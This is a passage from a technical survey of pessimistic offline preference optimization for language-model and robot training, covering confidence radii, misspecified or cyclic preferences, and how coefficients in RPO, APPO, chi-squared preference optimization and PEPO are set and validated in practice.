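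Restricting the class helps. For a linear layer on 4,096 fixed features, the same count gives a radius of about 59,000 at a million pairs, or 0.06 per pair. This requires the stronger assumption that the true reward is linear in those features.

### A radius from held-out labels

Jiang and Xie point out that held-out data give a reliable estimate of a fixed classifier's error, but estimating a policy's value from another policy's data requires coverage. The radius concerns how well rewards predict labels, so held-out labels can help set it.

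We can remove 𝒩 from the radius by splitting the data, a method statisticians call universal inference. We fit a reward r̂₁ on half the pairs, then form the set of all rewards whose log-likelihood on the other half is at least that of r̂₁ minus log(1/δ). Because r̂₁ does not depend on the second half, the Markov argument from the exact proof applies without a union bound, and the set contains the true reward with probability at least 1 − δ. The radius is now log(1/δ), which is 3.0 for δ = 0.05.

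In the ten-feature example, the reward fitted on 5,000 pairs scores about 26 higher than the zero reward on the other 5,000. The confidence set therefore excludes the zero reward, and the policy can leave the baseline. The counted radius was too large to allow this with the same 10,000 pairs.

If the network is very flexible, this set contains the true reward but also functions that memorize the second half and take arbitrary values elsewhere. The guarantee against the baseline then holds with a known radius, but the bound against other comparators can still be useless.

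### Does the penalty remove the radius?

The penalized method has no confidence set, but its η contains the same logarithm of the class size. For the billion-weight network with R = 1 and a million pairs, the formula gives an η of about 43. The average log loss varies by at most 1 across the class, so lowering the policy's value by more than 0.023 outweighs any worsening of fit. The labels therefore have almost as little effect on the penalized method as on the exact one.

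The penalty is still less sensitive to a wrong input than a radius is. If η suits the comparator when the class complexity is 9.2, but the user enters 104, the penalized bound rises by a factor of 1.8, while the exact method's bound rises by a factor of 3.4.

But unlike ζ, the best η also depends on C and κ. The same is true of the best β for χPO, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose it from data.

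### Preferences outside the reward class

No radius helps if the reward class excludes the true reward. Let r° be the reward in the class that best predicts the labels in the limit of unlimited data, and suppose the confidence set contains it. The usual argument then gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \big[V(\pi)-L(\pi)\big]+\big[V_{r^\circ}(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The last bracket is the amount by which r° overestimates the learned policy. It need not shrink as N grows, and good coverage of the comparator does not bound it, so single-policy concentrability is no longer enough for the guarantee.

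A reward class can fit the data perfectly and still leave out something people care about. In the example with weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for politeness, suppose people would also deduct 0.8 for a very long answer. If every answer in the data is short, a class without a length feature fits the labels perfectly. No reward in that class penalizes length, so the max-min policy may give correct, polite and very long answers. These are worth 0.2, while the baseline is worth 0.5, so even the guarantee against the baseline fails.

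### Preferences without any reward

Sometimes no reward function describes the preferences. Suppose three equal groups of annotators rank the responses a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Every annotator is consistent, but two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a.

If the data compare all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives a, b and c the same reward. With 10,000 comparisons, a model with a separate win probability for each pair fits better by about 570 in log-likelihood. The poor fit is therefore detectable, but a larger ζ doesn't fix it because it only adds reward functions that can't represent the cycle either.

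Without a true reward, the goal becomes finding a minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the cycle, this policy gives each response with probability 1/3. Huang and colleagues prove that data can cover a minimax winner and still not be enough to find one.

A small example, different from theirs, shows why. The data compare only a and b, which tie. In the first of two possible worlds, a beats an unseen response c 75% of the time, and c always beats b. In the second, a and b swap roles. Always answering a is a minimax winner in the first world, and always answering b is one in the second. The data cover both policies with a density ratio of 2, but the labels are coin flips in both worlds, so no method can tell which world it is in. Whatever policy a method returns, in one of the worlds some response beats it at least 58% of the time. This could not happen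 if preferences came from a reward function, because a tie between a and b would then mean that c does equally well against both.

Huang and colleagues respond with an iterative version of χPO and a stronger coverage condition. The algorithm fits a preference function to the labels and then trains the policy against itself. In each round, a response's reward is its predicted advantage over the current policy. With m unlabelled pairs from the reference policy, and leaving out logarithms of class sizes, the bound is

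$$\text{gap}\ \lesssim\ \min_{D\ge1}\Big\{s(\hat\pi,D)+D\Big(\frac{V}{\sqrt m}+\frac1{\sqrt N}\Big)\Big\}.$$

The term s(π̂, D) is the advantage over the learned policy of the strongest opponent overall, minus that of the strongest opponent whose chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is at most D on every prompt. The guarantee is therefore useful when some well-covered opponent is nearly as strong as the strongest overall. D appears only in the analysis, and the prescribed settings depend only on N, m and V, so the user does not need to know a coverage coefficient. In the two-world example, the strong opponent c is uncovered, so s does not vanish.

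*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) keeps the confidence set but fills it with preference functions instead of rewards. It first shows a problem with the obvious extension of max-min, which requires the policy to do well against every opponent under every allowed preference function. This can steer the policy toward unseen responses, whereas pessimism about rewards steers it away from them. Suppose the data establish that response *a* always beats *b* but never include *c*. The policy then answers *c* half the time, because an opponent that always answers *c* beats *a* and *b* in the worst case, and only *c* is sure to tie with it.

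Their remedy is to restrict the opponent to covered policies. For any two covered policies playing each other, the mean squared disagreement between two allowed preference functions must be at most K_pair times what it is on the data. In the example, the opponent can then choose only a and b, and the learned policy always answers a. If the set contains the true preference function p*, the learned policy satisfies, against every covered policy π,

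$$p^*(\hat\pi,\pi)\ \ge\ \tfrac12-2\sqrt{K_{\text{pair}}\;\varepsilon}.$$

Here p*(π̂, π) is the probability that the learned policy π̂ beats π, and ε bounds the mean absolute disagreement on the data between any two functions in the set. That disagreement is of order √(ζ/N), which gives a rate of N^(−1/4). An argument that uses the squared disagreement directly restores the 1/√N rate, because the coverage condition is stated in terms of squared disagreement, which is of order ζ/N.

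This result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because an uncovered response may still beat the learned policy. It also requires the radius and K_pair as inputs. Gupta and colleagues tested practical approximations on summarization and assistant tasks, with a language model as the judge. Quality did not decline with further training and ended higher than with DPO or a standard reinforcement-learning method.

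Allowing general preferences also makes the radius harder to set. For one prompt with 1,000 possible responses, a reward function has 999 free values after removing the common shift, while a preference function has 499,500 free win probabilities. A radius based on the size of the class is therefore larger for preference functions.

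## How are the coefficients set in practice, and what does tuning leave of the guarantee?

Experimenters have mostly set the coefficients by trial or convention rather than from the theorems' formulas. The chosen values are sometimes close to what a formula gives, but the formulas can give almost any value, depending on what is assumed for their unknowns.

### RPO: one small weight on imitation

In 2024 Liu and colleagues used RPO to train two models of about seven billion parameters, following the recipes of two public chat models, Zephyr-7b-beta and Zephyr-7b-gemma. The beta recipe uses preferences on about 60,000 prompts, and the gemma recipe uses about 7,000 preference pairs. They set η to 0.005 for both models after comparing values on part of the test data. They describe the selection criterion as evaluation performance in the main text and as validation loss in the appendix. They report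 no results for other values of η.

The list of remaining training settings has no β, but it has an entry called "eta", set to 0.01 for the beta model and 0.05 for the gemma model. These are probably the values of β. If so, the weight on the SFT loss, ηβ, is 0.00005 for the beta model and 0.00025 for the gemma model.

The gradients show how weak this is. For each pair, the DPO loss raises the log-probability of the preferred response with strength βσ(−d), where d is the implicit reward difference between the preferred and rejected responses. The SFT loss does so with strength ηβ. At the start of training d is zero, so the SFT loss pushes 1% as hard as the DPO loss. The two are equal only once d reaches 5.3. (If 0.005 was the weight on the whole SFT loss, η would be 0.5 and 0.1, and the SFT loss would start at 100% and 20% of the DPO loss's strength. The paper's wording favours the first reading.)

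Theorem 5.3 prescribes an η that depends on N, which is 60,000 for the beta recipe if we take one pair per prompt. The formula also needs the unknown R and log(𝒩/δ). The table uses three sizes of reward class: a very small one, a linear layer on 4,096 fixed features, and a network with seven billion weights, counted as in the previous section.

| log(𝒩/δ) | η for R = 1 | η for R = 3 | η for R = 5 |
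|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0046 | 0.00014 | 0.000003 |
| 48,000 (linear layer) | 0.32 | 0.0098 | 0.0002 |
| 82 billion (whole network) | 410 | 13 | 0.26 |

The value of 0.005 is almost exactly what the formula gives for R = 1 and a tiny class, and it is within a factor of two of the value for a linear layer with R = 3. This agreement means very little because the entries span eight orders of magnitude. Comparing the two recipes is more informative: with everything else equal, η should be 2.9 times larger for the gemma data because there are fewer pairs, but both recipes use the same value. The theorem's β is 1/√N, which is 0.012 for the gemma recipe and 0.004 for the other, so the probable settings are too large by factors of 4.2 and 2.4, respectively.

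RPO did better than DPO on each measure below. GPT-4 was the judge throughout.

| Measure | RPO, beta | DPO, beta | RPO, gemma | DPO, gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the reference model | 79.0% | 77.3% | 71.7% | 67.3% |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 7.38 | 7.28 | 7.92 | 7.69 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate against GPT-4 | 21.0% | 17.3% | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 23.3% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 15.4% |

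In direct comparisons on held-out prompts, RPO beat DPO 56% of the time with the beta recipe and 54% with gemma. Each figure comes from 150 prompts, so its standard error is up to four percentage points, and neither result is clearly different from 50%. On AlpacaEval, which has 805 questions, the length-adjusted difference for gemma amounts to about one question.

The training setup matters more than the choice between DPO and RPO. The official Zephyr-7b-beta, also a DPO model, has a length-adjusted win rate of 13.2%, eight points below the DPO model that Liu and colleagues trained. RPO scores only two points higher than their DPO model.

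They also found that RPO keeps the log-probability of preferred responses well above DPO's during training. They regard this as evidence of less overoptimization, but the SFT loss raises that log-probability directly, so it would rise whether or not overoptimization fell.

For mathematics, reasoning and coding, they divided each response's SFT loss by its number of tokens and set the weight to 0.2. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 45.3% with DPO to 49.9%, and results on the other tests ranged from 0.2 points worse to 3.4 points better. For a 200-token response, this weight equals 0.001 on the undivided loss. Dividing by length also changes the problem that the loss solves, because it amounts to using a baseline policy that favours short preferred responses and giving more weight to prompts that have them. The weight in this version can therefore be compared only roughly with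 the theorem's η.

The benchmarks also have different prompts from the training data. Corollary 5.8 of Liu and colleagues covers this case by multiplying the bound by the largest ratio of a prompt's probability in the new distribution to its probability in training. If some kind of prompt makes up 0.1% of the training prompts and 10% of the benchmark, the factor is at least 100. The corollary also requires the comparator to be the best policy on every prompt. Against a weaker comparator, the learned policy could do better on some prompts and worse on others, and a new distribution could give more weight to the prompts where it does worse.

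The ratio was checked by plotting text embeddings of the prompts, and the training and benchmark prompts overlapped. But the plots show only two dimensions out of 1,536, so prompts in an unfamiliar programming language, for instance, could lie in the middle of a plot and still be missing from the training data.

### APPO: about 33 on the fit term

In their implementation of APPO, Kang and Oh apply the weight λ to the policy's relative value instead of the fit term, and set it to 0.03 for all tasks. Dividing the loss by 0.03 gives a weight of about 33 on the fit term, which corresponds to λ in the theorem. Unlike η, this weight does not depend on the units of reward, because both terms are proportional to the reward.

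The theorem requires λ to exceed the comparator's largest trajectory ratio, K_traj. The experiments use 25-step segments. At that length, K_traj is about 33 if the comparator makes each step only 1.15 times as likely as the data does, and about 34 million if it makes each step twice as likely.

This comparison is too harsh in one respect. The theorem sums the value term over steps, but the implementation averages it, which makes it 25 times smaller relative to the fit term. The weight is then about 830 in the theorem's units, enough for a ratio of 1.3 at each step. The implementation also discounts future rewards and omits the dynamics model, so neither number is exact. But a trained robot policy concentrates on a few actions, while a mixed dataset spreads its probability widely, so the comparators of interest almost certainly exceed both limits.

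Kang and Oh varied λ and found that APPO learned successfully over a wide range, though tuning it well improved performance and stability. This fits the earlier two-response example, where the theorem's threshold was 10 but a weight of 5 was enough. They point out that APPO has one algorithmic coefficient while most competing methods have at least two. But they also found that other settings mattered, since training was more stable when the policy learning rate was a tenth of the value networks' and the target networks were updated more slowly.

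The tests used the same eight Meta-World robot-arm tasks as the MCP comparison, with 500 or 1,000 labels and five random seeds. The data came from partly trained agents that succeeded about half the time. Offline reinforcement learning can succeed with a wrong reward because staying close to the data is sometimes enough. Kang and Oh avoided this by using datasets on which training with random or constant rewards fails.

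Their strongest competitor was MR, which fits the same reward model and then runs a standard offline reinforcement-learning method. Averaged over the 16 combinations of task and label count, APPO succeeded 55% of the time and MR 50%. Each won eight of the combinations. APPO's higher average comes from two button-pressing tasks:

| Task, with 500 labels | APPO | MR | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
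| Press button | 54% | 10% | 88% |
| Press button behind wall | 64% | 0.3% | 56% |
| Turn dial | 81% | 61% | 75% |
| Sweep | 27% | 87% | 98% |
| Close box | 18% | 29% | 93% |

Without the two button tasks, MR averages 65% and APPO 53%. On a second type of dataset, which mixes expert and random behaviour, APPO did better than MR on both tasks tested. With 500 labels, for example, APPO turned the dial 32% of the time and MR 16%.

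The last column of the table shows the same method as MR but trained on the true reward. APPO beat it on two tasks. Training on the true reward leaves no reward error to guard against, so better pessimism about the reward cannot explain these results, and part of APPO's advantage must come from how it optimizes the policy.

The labels also differ from those in the theory, which assumes Bradley-Terry annotators who sometimes prefer the worse segment. In the experiments, a program compared the true rewards of the two segments. It recorded a tie if they differed by less than 12.5 and otherwise always marked the segment with the higher reward as preferred.

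### Chi-squared preference optimization: results over a grid

Huang and colleagues published results for several settings, which show the effect of tuning. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize online posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. They consider β = 0.05 and one epoch (one pass through the data) standard for DPO, and they also tried a smaller β and more epochs to induce overoptimization. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three seeds.

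| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

Averaged over the six settings, χPO gets 53% and DPO gets 27%. With the best setting for each method, the figures are 56.5% and 55.8%, which is no clear difference. On this task, a bad choice of β lowers performance much less with χPO than with DPO, but χPO does not improve on a well-tuned DPO.

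The theory predicts DPO's collapse at the smaller β. With R = 1 and β = 0.005, DPO can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to e^200, and χPO by a factor of about 200. The same β therefore regularizes the two methods by different amounts, and Huang and colleagues found that χPO stayed much closer to the reference policy. They describe χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the table's values of β span a factor of ten.

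Their theorem leaves out a universal constant, so it doesn't give a number for β, but the version with an explicit reward model does. When the comparator's coverage is unknown, that version sets β to about κ√(ζ/N) in χPO's convention. For 100,000 pairs, R = 1 and ζ = 10, β is 0.05, the standard value. For a model class with a billion weights, β is about 1,800, and the policy would hardly move from the reference. As with RPO, the formula agrees with practice only if the model class is effectively tiny.

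With β = 0.05, extra epochs made χPO worse. This is harder to reconcile with the theorem, which concerns the policy that fits the data best, because more epochs should bring training closer to that policy. Stopping after one or two epochs is another form of regularization, and no theorem here gives a rule for when to stop.

### PEPO: small ensembles up to 34 billion parameters

Barla and colleagues trained PEPO with ensembles of two to four members on Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-34B. They report consistent improvements over DPO on the three smaller models and convincing performance on the largest.

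In theory, the probability that all L members of an ensemble overestimate a given response is at most (3/4)^L, which is 56% for two members and 32% for four. The theorem uses an ensemble large enough to make this probability small for all responses at once, while ensembles used in practice don't guarantee pessimism even for a single response. The results therefore support the general idea of trusting responses on which the members agree, but provide little evidence about the ensemble size the theorem prescribes.

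### Does a theorem cover a tuned coefficient?

Theorem 5.3 of Liu and colleagues is stated for a fixed η, so it doesn't directly cover a value picked by benchmark score, but its proof extends to that case with almost no change. The only random event in the proof is that every reward function far from the true reward fits the data worse than the true reward does, up to a chance term, and this event doesn't involve η. For a finite class, the earlier bound of ηκ²C²/4 + 2Λ/(ηN), plus the KL term, therefore holds for all positive η and β at once, including values chosen after looking at the data.

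So tuning does not invalidate the guarantee, but it can make the guarantee useless. With R = 1, N = 60,000 and η = 0.005, the first two terms are 0.032C² + Λ/150. If Λ is 10 and C is 1, they add up to 0.10. If Λ is 48,000, as for the linear layer, they add up to 320 times the reward range. (For RPO the bound also needs the min-max order to give the max-min policy.)

The guarantee against the baseline is just as sensitive. With η = 0.005, it allows the policy to fall below the baseline by the whole reward range if the true reward's average log loss is 0.005 higher than the best fit's. In the earlier example of a network that could fit every label, the difference was 0.35.

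The other methods behave similarly. APPO's guarantee covers the comparators with K_traj below the chosen λ. For χPO, if the policies come from a fixed class of rewards, the fitted reward is the same for every β, so its bound also holds for all β at once. For this to apply to a language model, the model would have to represent the optimal regularized policy for each β the user might select.

The remaining problem is how to find a coefficient for which the bound is small.

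### Why held-out preferences are a poor guide

The easiest test is the preference loss on held-out pairs. It detects overfitting on the kinds of responses in the data, but pessimism is meant to protect against errors on other kinds of responses, which the held-out pairs also lack.

In the three-response example, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for a and b, so no number of held-out comparisons of a and b can show how often the policy answers c.

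The SFT loss removes c for any positive η, but it also pulls the ratio between a and b towards their ratio among preferred responses. When β is small, the ratio among preferred responses is much less extreme than the one DPO needs to fit the labels, so a larger η makes the held-out preference loss worse. Someone choosing η by that loss would make it as small as possible and would see no harm in setting it to zero, even though the SFT loss would then no longer remove c.

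Using the complete RPO loss for selection would be worse. That loss includes ηβ times a positive number, so it favors smaller values of η regardless of the policy. Barla and colleagues similarly call validation loss unreliable for deciding when to stop training, because it is only a loose proxy for the quality of the responses a model generates.

Estimating each candidate policy's value from the old data doesn't solve the problem, because the estimates are least accurate for the policies furthest from the data.

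### What fresh ratings can restore

Suppose instead that people rate new responses from each candidate policy. In the three-response example, twenty comparisons between c and a would almost always show that a policy that answers c is worse than one that answers a. Response c has only a 27% chance of winning each comparison, so its chance of winning a majority is below 1%.

In general, let there be k candidates, each with n independent ratings between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the candidate with the highest average rating has a true mean rating within

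$$2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the best candidate's. With 11 candidates, 1,000 ratings each and δ = 0.05, this is 0.11. With 110 candidates it is only 0.13, so trying more values is cheap in statistical terms.

If the ratings measure the true reward, divided by R, this has a useful consequence for the penalized method. Train one policy for each η on a grid where each value is twice the one before. For any comparator within the grid's range, some candidate's η is within a factor of √2 of the best value, which raises its bound by at most 6%. Leaving out the KL term, and writing ε for the expression above, the selected policy satisfies

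$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 1.06\;\kappa\,C(\pi)\sqrt{\frac{2\Lambda}{N}}+\varepsilon R.$$

This bound is linear in C, like the exact method's, and it holds for all those comparators simultaneously. With a fixed η chosen without knowing C, the bound was quadratic in C. Using fresh ratings to choose η therefore restores the linear dependence, and the user doesn't need to know κ or C. Eleven values of η are enough to cover a thousandfold range of κC.

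Adding the baseline policy to the candidates also ensures that the selected policy is at most εR worse than the baseline. This guarantee needs no assumption about the reward class, the optimizer or the order of max and min, so it would also hold for a set of DPO models. Pessimism still matters because selection can only return a good policy if one of the candidates is good. In the summarization experiment, one of the DPO settings was about as good as the best χPO setting. In Huang and colleagues' counterexample, no DPO setting is good, because the gap shrinks only like 1/log N even with the best β.

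However, eleven candidates with 1,000 ratings each require 11,000 new labels, more than the 10,000 preference pairs in several of the examples above. The offline setting rules out such labels by definition. They are also more informative than the original data because they cover the trained policies' own responses. Someone who can collect them could instead add them to the training data and refit the reward.

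Typical evaluations are much smaller. With two candidates and 150 ratings each, the expression above is 0.24, so the test could miss a large difference. For the robot tasks, one can select by success rate in a simulator, which makes ratings easy to collect, but then one could also train in the simulator.

Three further conditions affect what selection guarantees:

- The ratings must measure the reward. Experiments usually measure win rates, which can rank policies differently. A policy whose answers always lead the baseline's by 1 wins 73% of comparisons. One whose answers lead by 4 half the time and trail by 1 otherwise wins 63%, although its average lead is 1.5.
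- The judge must share people's preferences. If a language model's ratings of each candidate are off by up to b on average, selection can lose another 2b, and more ratings from the same judge don't reduce this.
- The candidates must not depend on the ratings. If someone reuses the same prompts and ratings to decide what to try next, log k in the formula can grow to the order of k. With 50 candidates and 1,000 ratings each, the possible loss rises from 0.12 to 0.28, even if each test reveals only whether the new candidate beat the best so far.

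The winning score is also too high on average, because the candidate with the highest average rating tends to be one whose rating was raised by chance. Measuring its quality accurately requires a separate set of prompts. In their direct comparisons with DPO, Liu and colleagues used prompts that had played no part in choosing η.
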